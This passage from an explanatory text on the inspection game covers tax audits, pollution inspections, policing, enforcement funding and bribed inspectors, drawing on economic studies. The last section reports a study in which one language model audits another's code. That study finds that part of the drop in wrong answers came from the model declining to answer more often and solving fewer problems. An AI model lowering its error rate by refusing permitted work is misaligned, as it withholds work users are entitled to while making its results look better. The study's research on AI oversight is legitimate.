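| Third town | 5 | 2.5 | 25% | 20% |

A researcher who compared the first two towns would find that twice as many inspections came with no less theft. Comparing the first and third, he would find half as much theft with no extra inspections. An inspector in the first town who committed to checking slightly more than 20% of cases would end theft there, but the researcher might conclude from these comparisons that inspections are useless.

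Real inspectors go first to the places where they suspect someone is breaking the rules. Dirty factories then get the most visits, so inspections seem to go with pollution. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to inspect. Random assignment also prevents inspectors from responding to what they find, so researchers can use such an experiment to study Becker's question, how people react to a given inspection rate. They need other evidence to study whether inspectors relax after a penalty rises, which is Tsebelis's question.

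### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, a bank or another third party had already reported to the tax authority. People had hidden around two fifths of the income that only they reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. For example, if third parties report 95 of every 100 kroner and people hide only two fifths of the other 5, they hide 2% of their income.

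The inspection game explains this pattern well because it predicts few violations where checking costs almost nothing, as when a computer compares a tax return with an employer's report. Louis Wilde argued in 1986 that more third-party reports would improve compliance more than better-aimed audits would, and the Danish figures support him. We can't conclude from them that every wage earner would cheat if he could, since people with business income may differ from wage earners in other ways.

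Both the audits and the letters raised self-reported income, but neither changed the income that third parties reported. Letters that stated a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. This is good evidence that people respond to the inspection rate when they are told what it is.

Danes facing higher marginal tax rates hid slightly more of their self-reported income. This goes against the tax model of Graetz and colleagues, in which a higher tax makes audits more worthwhile and so reduces evasion. The effect was small compared with what people did legally to reduce their tax.

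### Extra visits to polluting factories

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat ignore its strict pollution standards. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

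The researchers attributed the result to which plants were visited, rather than to inspections being ineffective. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Suppose 10 plants in 100 pollute far above the limit. A hundred random visits will include about 10 to such plants, but if the regulator's suspicions are right three times in ten, a hundred visits of its own choosing will include about 30.

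To measure the value of this discretion, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that receives an imprecise signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. The regulator targeted its visits aggressively, with half of the plants receiving fewer than one inspection a year while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, visits that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

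The factor of three comes from the model, so the exact figure depends on the model's account of how the regulator picks plants. The small effect of the random visits is an experimental result and doesn't depend on the model. It measures the effect of adding untargeted inspections, and is weak evidence about what would happen if the regulator stopped inspecting. The regulator's information was also poor, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Better information about which plants to inspect may therefore help more than a larger staff.

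### What people learn from an audit

In practice, audits change what people report for years afterwards. In the inspection game, an audit would have no such effect, because the inspectee already knows the inspection rate and would learn nothing from being audited.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) compared people whom the IRS, the US tax authority, had audited at random with similar taxpayers it had not picked. The audited group paid more tax in every period of the 14 years observed. Discounted to the year of the audit, the extra payments came to 3.2 times what the audit had brought in. Studies in other countries found yearly effects of 20% to 35% of the initial revenue.

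In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw used a random audit programme in Britain covering more than 53,000 returns. Reported tax rose for five years after an audit, and this change in reporting made up 60% to 65% of all the revenue from auditing. Later payments were therefore 1.5 to 1.9 times what the auditors collected directly, well below the American figure.

These results contrast with the bomb-crater effect, the drop in honesty that Fedeli and colleagues saw in the laboratory straight after an audit. Participants in that experiment knew that audits were random. A real taxpayer who is audited probably wonders what he did to attract the audit and expects the tax office to keep watching him.

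Two details suggest that people are learning about more than the audit rate. First, Advani and colleagues found that only people with errors in their returns changed their behaviour. Deterrence would produce this pattern, since honest people have nothing to correct, but it would also appear if some of those people had misunderstood the rules. Second, the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, found something similar in random American audits from 2006 to 2009. Taxpayers whose income varied widely soon went back to their old behaviour, and the effect faded quickly for income that no third party reported.

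A plausible reason is that an audit leaves a record. Once the tax office knows that a landlord collects 12,000 a year in rent, a return showing 5,000 looks suspicious. A musician's earnings may have halved since the audit, so the old record is a poor guide to this year's. If this explanation is right, an audit makes later checks cheaper and more accurate. The basic inspection game cannot represent this because it carries no information from one encounter to the next.

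The two American studies differ on high earners. DeBacker and colleagues found no positive effect in the top fifth of the income distribution. Boning and colleagues attribute this to *mean reversion*, the tendency of people with unusually high incomes in one year to earn less in the next. Their tax payments would have dropped without any audit, so an analysis that doesn't allow for this will mistake the drop for a failure of deterrence. Boning and colleagues corrected for it and found similar effects at all income levels, although their estimates for the top 1% are imprecise.

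Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that face-to-face audits generally have strong positive effects on later compliance, but that postal audits sometimes reduce it. Someone hiding cash income who receives a letter about one missing receipt may well conclude that the tax office sees very little. Among firms, *Hard versus Soft Intervention* (2026) compares 1,974 randomised audits with 8,000 information letters. The audits raised payroll tax payments immediately and significantly, and the letters had a weaker effect.

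### More police or longer sentences?

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment, roughly the chance of being caught, from its severity. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found an unusually clean test of certainty in Buenos Aires. After terrorists bombed the city's main Jewish centre in July 1994, the government posted police guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions. Car theft on blocks with a guard fell by about 75% compared with other blocks, but hardly at all one or two blocks away. The guards were there because of the bombing and would have stayed even if car theft had stopped, so they were in effect inspectors committed to a fixed inspection rate.

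Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds too little deterrence to justify the cost. In 2017 the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

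Three explanations fit this pattern. Becker's explanation is that offenders like risk. Tsebelis's is that the police patrol less when penalties rise. The third is that many people don't know the penalty or don't think far ahead. For them, raising a sentence from ten years to twelve changes nothing until a decade after their arrest. To choose among these explanations, we need cases in which the penalty changes and the police can't react.

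In August 2006, Italy released thousands of prisoners early. Anyone who committed a serious new offence within five years would serve the remainder of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people released on the same day with different amounts of time left to serve therefore faced different penalties for the same crime, and the police could not practically patrol differently for each of them. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova estimated in 2009 that each additional month of expected prison time reduced reoffending by about 1.3%.

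Harsher penalties therefore deter people when enforcement stays the same and people know exactly what they risk. This supports Becker's prediction under his own assumption and doesn't contradict Tsebelis, whose argument concerns penalties that rise for everybody. In the earlier example of two neighbours who share one inspector, doubling the penalty for the first neighbour stopped him from stealing, while total theft stayed the same.

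*Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) presents a British version of Tsebelis's game in which harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less surely than incentives for law-abiding people. This result holds as long as the authority doesn't change its level of enforcement, but Tsebelis expects the authority to change it.

### Handcuffs for Italian tax evaders

Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, tried to apply the inspection game directly to a national policy. They object that Tsebelis treats the two sides' payoffs as independent, although a tax agency collects the fines, as Munich's transport company does. If the tax due is T, the fine is d times the tax and an audit costs c, the equilibrium rates are

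evasion rate = c/(T × (1 + d)), audit rate = 1/(1 + d).

Suppose a taxpayer owes 1,000 and an audit costs 300. Raising the fine from 500 to 2,000 cuts the evasion rate from 20% to 10% and the audit rate from 67% to 33%.

In 1982 Italy seemed to get tougher on tax evasion by making it a crime, under a law nicknamed "handcuffs for evaders". But the law covered trivial and formal breaches as well as serious ones, and public prosecutors received hundreds of thousands of complaints. Most cases concerned small taxpayers and expired before the courts reached them, and hardly anyone went to prison. Governments have also declared at least 26 amnesties since 1973.

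Failure to collect fines can change the game's equilibrium. Under the heavier fine, an audited evader owes 3,000. If the state collects from only one in five of the evaders it audits, the average loss after an audit is 600. That is less than the 1,000 the evader saved, so everybody evades even if the agency audits them all. If the state collects from only one in twenty, an audit brings in 150 on average and costs 300, so the agency stops auditing too. Chiarini and Marzano believe Italy reached this outcome, with taxpayers evading and the state not enforcing. They blame the government's inability to apply the penalty, not the penalty itself.

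The account is persuasive as history but weak as a test. Chiarini and Marzano don't compare evasion before and after 1982, and they have no data on audit rates over time. Their main figures are official estimates that Italians hid about 250 billion euros of sales from value added tax and that the underground economy exceeded 16% of national output. The first estimate dates from about thirty years after the law. Evasion on that scale could have many other explanations, including a large number of small firms whose income no third party reports.

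They also argue that with a very high penalty, the likely equilibrium outcome is an honest taxpayer and an agency that audits. This is doubtful, because by their own formula a higher penalty makes audits rarer. In the example with the heavier fine, the most common outcome is an honest taxpayer and no audit, which occurs in 60% of cases.

The Italian case shows that harsher penalties can make punishment less certain in a way that neither Becker nor Tsebelis modelled. In Tsebelis's model, police check less when penalties rise because they have less to gain from checking. In Italy, the harsher law created more cases than prosecutors could handle.

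### Do inspectors follow the violations?

The inspection game assumes that inspectors respond to violations, and in Gujarat they did, at least in choosing where to go. Tsebelis's argument also requires the total number of inspections to fall when people comply more, which will not happen if inspectors make a fixed number of visits, however well they target them.

American tax audits offer a way to check. Beer and colleagues cite an IRS estimate that individuals underreported their taxes by an average of 278 billion dollars a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed. If the IRS behaved like the inspector in the basic game, it would keep auditing each group until an extra dollar spent on audits brought in only one more dollar. Boning and colleagues used IRS records of auditors' hours and overheads to calculate the return on in-person audits.

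| Taxpayers' income | Average cost of an audit | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 |

Only the figure for the bottom half of earners is near the prediction. An agency trying to raise the most revenue from a fixed budget would move auditors from the lowest-earning group to the highest until a dollar spent on either group brought in the same amount, but IRS guidelines tell auditors to keep a balanced mix of cases by criteria other than revenue. The gap would be even wider if the IRS counted later payments. With those included, and allowing for fixed overheads, a dollar spent auditing people between the 90th and 99th income percentiles brings in nearly $13.

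The IRS audit rate for returns filed between 2010 and 2014 fell by 40%. Revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same, though it would have risen if auditors had dropped the least promising cases first. The IRS cut audits for all income groups, at a time when it had less money to spend. These figures give no reason to think it audited less because Americans had become more honest.

In a system like this, the number of inspections depends mainly on the budget, so Becker's assumption that the inspection rate is given is closer to the truth than Tsebelis's assumption that police adjust how often they inspect. A heavier fine should reduce evasion, but only among people who know about it and have some idea of how often the IRS checks. Taxpayers paid more for 14 years after a single random audit, which suggests that many had a poor idea of what they risked before the audit.

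## Who pays for the inspector, and who checks the inspector?

The IRS's budget largely determines how many returns it audits, and that budget comes from taxes, which most people would rather have others pay. Any group that hires an inspector to stop free riding has the same problem, because its members would rather have others pay the inspector.

### A fee for audits

In the four-person contribution game, a member gains 12 tokens by keeping his 20, whatever the others give. Suppose the members hire an inspector who audits each of them with probability 0.25 and fines anyone who gave nothing 48 tokens, with proportionally smaller fines for those who gave something. The expected fine for giving nothing is 12, which cancels the gain, so everybody gives (assuming that an indifferent member complies). An audit costs 4 tokens and the inspector carries out one per round on average, so each member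 pays 1 and ends up with 31, instead of the 20 he would have if nobody gave. Because everybody gives, the inspector never catches anyone, so he has to be committed to his audit rate, and fines cannot pay his wages.

The fee is itself a contribution to a shared good, since audits protect every member's earnings, whether or not he has paid. Suppose the inspector takes the job only if the fees cover enough audits to deter free riding, and keeps whatever he has received. With a fine of 48, he needs all four fees. If the other three members pay, the fourth earns 31 by paying and 20 by refusing. If nobody else pays, a member who pays loses his token and gets no audits. So everyone paying is an equilibrium, and so is nobody paying. A member gains on average by paying if the chance that the other three will pay is more than one in twelve.

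If the fine rises to 64, an audit rate of 0.1875 is enough, and three fees cover it. If all four members plan to pay, each would earn 32 instead of 31 by dropping out. The group is back in a threshold game, where three members pay and each would rather be the one who doesn't. The heavier fine makes enforcement cheaper, but it brings back free riding because the fourth fee is no longer needed.

Members have a much stronger reason to stay out if they can refuse to be audited at all. If three members bind themselves to the scheme, each earns 23, still more than 20, while the outsider keeps his tokens and earns 44. A member of a four-person scheme therefore gains 13 by leaving if he expects the other three to carry on. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl showed in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that sanctioning institutions covering only part of a group can be an equilibrium. In their experiment,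 players often formed institutions but seldom accepted one that let somebody stay out and free-ride. An agreement that lapses unless all four sign removes the temptation to leave but gives each of them a veto.

### Second-order free riding

*Second-order free riding* means benefiting from enforcement while leaving others to pay for it. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that anyone who rewards or punishes others to make them contribute is providing a public good. Some critics of Olson had concluded that his private rewards and penalties explain nothing, because people who won't contribute to a shared good won't pay to make others contribute either. Oliver replied that contributing and paying for enforcement have different costs and benefits. In the audit example, giving 20 tokens always leaves a member 12 worse off, whereas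 a fee of 1 brings him 12 if his fee is the one that secures the inspector.

Oliver also noticed that rewards and punishments cost the enforcer different amounts, although they can have the same effect on the recipient. Suppose a union has 100 workers and pays 10 for each reward or punishment. If 95 workers join a strike, rewarding them costs 950, and punishing the other five costs 50. If only five join, the costs are reversed. Rewards therefore suit a charity that needs a few large donors, while strikes and vaccination campaigns, which need almost everybody, tend to rely on penalties.

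Even punishment that takes little effort has problems. If enough parents vaccinate their children anyway, a school has little reason to pursue the rest, so enforcement lapses, more parents stop vaccinating, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. This resembles the cycle between drivers and police, but it can occur without a reward for each catch, as long as the enforcer cares about the shared good and acts when it is in danger. People who have been punished may also retaliate or lose interest in the group, which Oliver thought particularly damaging for unions and tenants' groups because they rely on having many members.

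In 1986, the Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for enforcement. Before each decision about the shared good, members of four-person groups could put money into a fund for punishing the lowest contributor. Those who trusted other people least gave less to the shared good but more to the fund. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups and got the same main results. The Americans trusted others more and cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no fund, but they did not differ as predicted in how much they paid into it.

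Audits can help even when they are too weak to deter a selfish person. In *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, Kube and Traxler (2010) had 96 students in Bonn play the four-person game once with random audits and once without. Members had a one-in-eight chance of being audited and the fine was 1.2 per token held back, so keeping a token gained a member 0.6, against an expected fine of only 0.15. In both versions members could also pay to punish one another. The table compares the students who began with audits to those who began without.

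| | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| Lost by punishing and being punished | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Lost to fines | – | 0.8 |
| Average earnings | 18.6 | 24.7 |

Students punished one another less when there were audits, partly because there was less to punish. They also seem to have left some of the enforcement to the inspector. For the same contributions by others, they assigned 18% fewer punishment points, though this difference was only marginally significant. The earnings leave out the cost of running the audits. At 4 per audit, this cost would be 0.5 per member, a small part of the gain of 6.

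Removing the audits had a less encouraging effect. Students who started with audits and then played without them gave 13.1 instead of 15.1, and they punished one another slightly less than before. A group that has relied on an inspector for enforcement may not resume enforcing the rules itself after the inspector leaves.

### Paying in advance

In most punishment experiments, members decide whether to punish after they have seen a free rider. With Yamagishi's fund, people pay for enforcement beforehand, as they do for a police force. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, call this *pool punishment* and compare it with *peer punishment*, in which individuals act on their own.

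The argument for the pool is that it lets the group see who supports punishing free riders. When everybody contributes, nobody has to punish anyone, so members who would punish look the same as those who wouldn't. Those who wouldn't can spread unnoticed until free riding becomes safe. Members pay into a pool in advance, so the group can see who hasn't paid and fine them too.

Sigmund and colleagues tested this with a model of 100 players who copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new. The model draws groups of five at random. Anyone may stay out and earn 1. If all five contribute, each earns 2, or 1.3 if they also pay 0.7 into the pool. If nobody contributes, each earns 0.

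| | Pool fines only those who don't contribute | Pool also fines those who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for both the good and the pool | 1/7 | nearly all |
| Pay for the good only | 2/7 | almost none |
| Pay for nothing | 2/7 | almost none |
| Stay out | 2/7 | almost none |

The fractions show how much of the time each behaviour prevails in the long run. Fining second-order free riders turns an occasional success into a lasting one. In the audit example, the inspector could impose this fine on the same visit. With an audit rate of 0.1875, paying the fee of 1 would be worthwhile if the fine for not paying it were above 5.33.

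The result depends on players being free to stay out. If everyone must take part, free riders take over and remain. Players who can leave will abandon a group full of free riders, and once most have left, contributors can start again. Each new start gives those who pay into the pool another chance to establish themselves.

The pool is also expensive, because its members pay 0.7 even when there is nobody to punish, whereas peer punishers pay nothing once everyone contributes. When the two methods compete in the model, peer punishment wins unless players also punish second-order free riders. In that case, the pool wins and average income falls. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

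A group can also end up paying for an inspector who achieves nothing. Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compare two ways of protecting a shared resource. Users either punish one another or pay guards through a tax. Guards can prevent overuse under a wider range of conditions, but they can also sustain an outcome in which everyone overuses the resource and pays the penalty. In the audit example, a fine of 40 would produce this outcome. The expected fine would be 10, less than the gain of 12 from keeping the tokens, so all four members would keep them. Even if the group returned the fines, each member would earn 19, one less than with no inspector.

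### Farmers who watch one another

The cost of enforcement matters much less if people can check on one another while doing something they would do anyway. In 1991 Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems without guards, in which farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer whose turn it is can take his share or steal more, and the farmers waiting their turn can watch him or not.

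In a simplified version with the theft game's numbers, a farmer gains 5 by stealing water and loses 25 if anyone sees him. The waiting farmers lose 10 in total from a theft, but they get the water back if one of them is watching. Watching lowers a waiting farmer's payoff by only 0.5, because he is already standing near the canal.

| Who loses the stolen water | Theft rate in equilibrium |
|---|---|
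| The next farmer alone | 5% |
| Three waiting farmers, equally | 17% |
| Nine waiting farmers, equally | 55% |
| Three waiting farmers, with a reward of 10 for each one who sees the theft | 4% |

If the next farmer bears the whole loss, this is the ordinary inspection game with a low inspection cost, and the theft rate is 0.5/10, or 5%. If watching cost 5, as in the original theft game, the rate would be 50%. With three farmers waiting, each has only 3.33 to lose and a 14% chance that one of the others is watching anyway, so theft must be more common before watching is worthwhile. This is second-order free riding again, and it gets worse as the number of farmers grows. A private reward for the watcher largely removes it. Theft doesn't disappear in any row, which agrees with Weissing and Ostrom's conclusion that farmers who police themselves will usually have some theft unless watching costs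 almost nothing.

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) collects real cases of this kind, in which communities shared a common-pool good for generations without ruining it, privatising it or having an outside authority enforce limits. They include Swiss and Japanese villages with shared pastures and forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Many economists had held that users would ruin such a good unless it was privatised or an outside authority enforced limits.

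In some of the Spanish irrigation systems, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to go on a little longer, and the next farmer would like to start early. Both are at the canal to look after their own water, and each one's presence deters the other from taking extra, so monitoring is a by-product of irrigating.

Pastures and forests are harder to watch, and the villages rewarded people for checking them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who fined a villager for sending too many cows to the shared alp could keep half the fine. In the Japanese village of Hirano, patrols looked for people who entered the commons out of season, and could demand cash and saké from those they caught. Such rewards shrink when everybody obeys, so they work best when checking takes little effort or the post brings other benefits, such as standing in the village.

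Rewards for enforcers can come from other people as well. Oliver's example is a charity campaign in which business leaders receive lunches and a mention in the newspaper for pressing their employees to give. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* compares rewarding those who enforce with punishing those who do not, and finds rewards more promising. Someone must supply these rewards too, but thanking an enforcer takes far less effort than spending a day on patrol.

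Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-policing can work but not how often it does. She also examined failures, most of which lacked several features that the lasting systems shared, such as monitors who were users or answered to the users.

### Inspectors who take bribes

So far the inspector has reported whatever he finds. Suppose instead that he accepts a bribe of 24 to not report a free rider who would otherwise be fined 48. At an audit rate of 0.25, a free rider now pays 6 on average and still gains 12, so everybody free rides. The members are then paying for an inspector who deters no one and collects a bribe in almost every audit.

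In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would be a real loss. If an inspector who takes a bribe of 24 has a one in ten chance of being caught and dismissed, but keeps the money either way, the job must be worth at least 240 more to him than the alternative. A higher salary can't deter him in his last year, when he has no future salary to lose, so Becker and Stigler added a pension that he forfeits if dismissed.

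To keep this from becoming expensive, they suggested charging recruits an entrance fee. At an interest rate of 5%, an inspector would pay 240 on joining, receive an extra 12 a year and get the 240 back on retiring. The fee is in effect a deposit. Few recruits could afford a large one, though, and an employer who holds it has a reason to invent grounds for dismissal.

Heavy fines also have a disadvantage. If doubling the fine doubles the bribe, the deposit has to double too. Becker's cheap policy of rare checks and very large fines therefore requires inspectors who can resist very large bribes.

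Becker and Stigler's other suggestion was to let enforcers keep the fines. An inspector who earns 48 by reporting a free rider won't accept 24 to stay silent. But like the inspector in the theft game, he then earns nothing when people comply, and he might be tempted to accuse the innocent.

### Who hires the auditor?

An inspector who depends on the party he inspects can be captured without a bribe. In Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues later doubled inspections at some factories, large polluters had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

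In an experiment published in 2013, the same researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a separate team repeated some of the auditors' chimney measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their reports.

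Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

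The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The central fund works like the pool of fees in the audit example. Somebody has to pay into it, but no single factory can use its share to influence the result. Checking the auditors did not lead to an endless chain of checkers, because a few repeat measurements put many auditors at risk.

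### Penalising one side of a bribe

Bribery takes two people, which changes the effect of penalties. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) models a briber, an official who always keeps the bribe but chooses whether to return the favour, and an inspector who most wants to catch a completed exchange.

Suppose a bribe of 10 buys a favour worth 50, and the official values keeping his word at 5 because it protects his reputation among bribers. If the inspector comes, the briber loses 20 for bribing and another 40 if he received the favour, and the official loses an extra 20 if he granted it. An inspection costs 5 and is worth 10 if it uncovers only a bribe, or 20 if it uncovers both the bribe and the favour.

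| | Bribes offered | Favours granted in return | Completed exchanges | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36% | 38% | 13.6% | 25% |
| Official's penalty for the favour doubled | 39% | 28% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Briber's penalty for bribing doubled | 33% | 50% | 16.7% | 25% |

Each player again acts at a rate that keeps another player indifferent. The official's payoffs fix the inspection rate, so a heavier penalty for the briber doesn't change it. For the briber to remain indifferent, the official must become more likely to return the favour. Fewer people then offer bribes, but more bribes succeed. A heavier penalty for the official halves the inspection rate and makes him less likely to return the favour, so fewer exchanges are completed even though more people offer bribes.

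Spengler concludes that the law should punish officials severely for granting favours but punish bribers as little as possible, whereas German law sets the same maximum sentences for both. The conclusion depends on the briber, the official and the inspector all randomising between their options. If the official's penalty is so light that he always returns the favour, the game reduces to Tsebelis's, and penalties for the briber affect only how often the inspector inspects. Spengler also assumes that nobody can bribe the inspector, so the model doesn't cover who checks him.

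### Training an inspector and an inspectee together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, used language models as both players. One model writes a program to solve a problem or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, examines the program and either writes a test meant to expose a mistake or lets it pass. Rewards during training shape how often each model makes each choice. The researchers' analysis yields the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game, in which heavier penalties for wrong answers weaken the auditor's reason to look for them. They therefore used a program to adjust both models' rewards during training. It chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had just performed on problems held back from training. The share of problems that the first model answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%. With the better of two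 fixed sets of rewards it ended at 60%, so the adjustable rewards cut wrong answers by 52% relative to that baseline. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a second set of problems, wrong answers were 32% lower than with fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. But the model declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall, so part of the improvement came from answering fewer problems.
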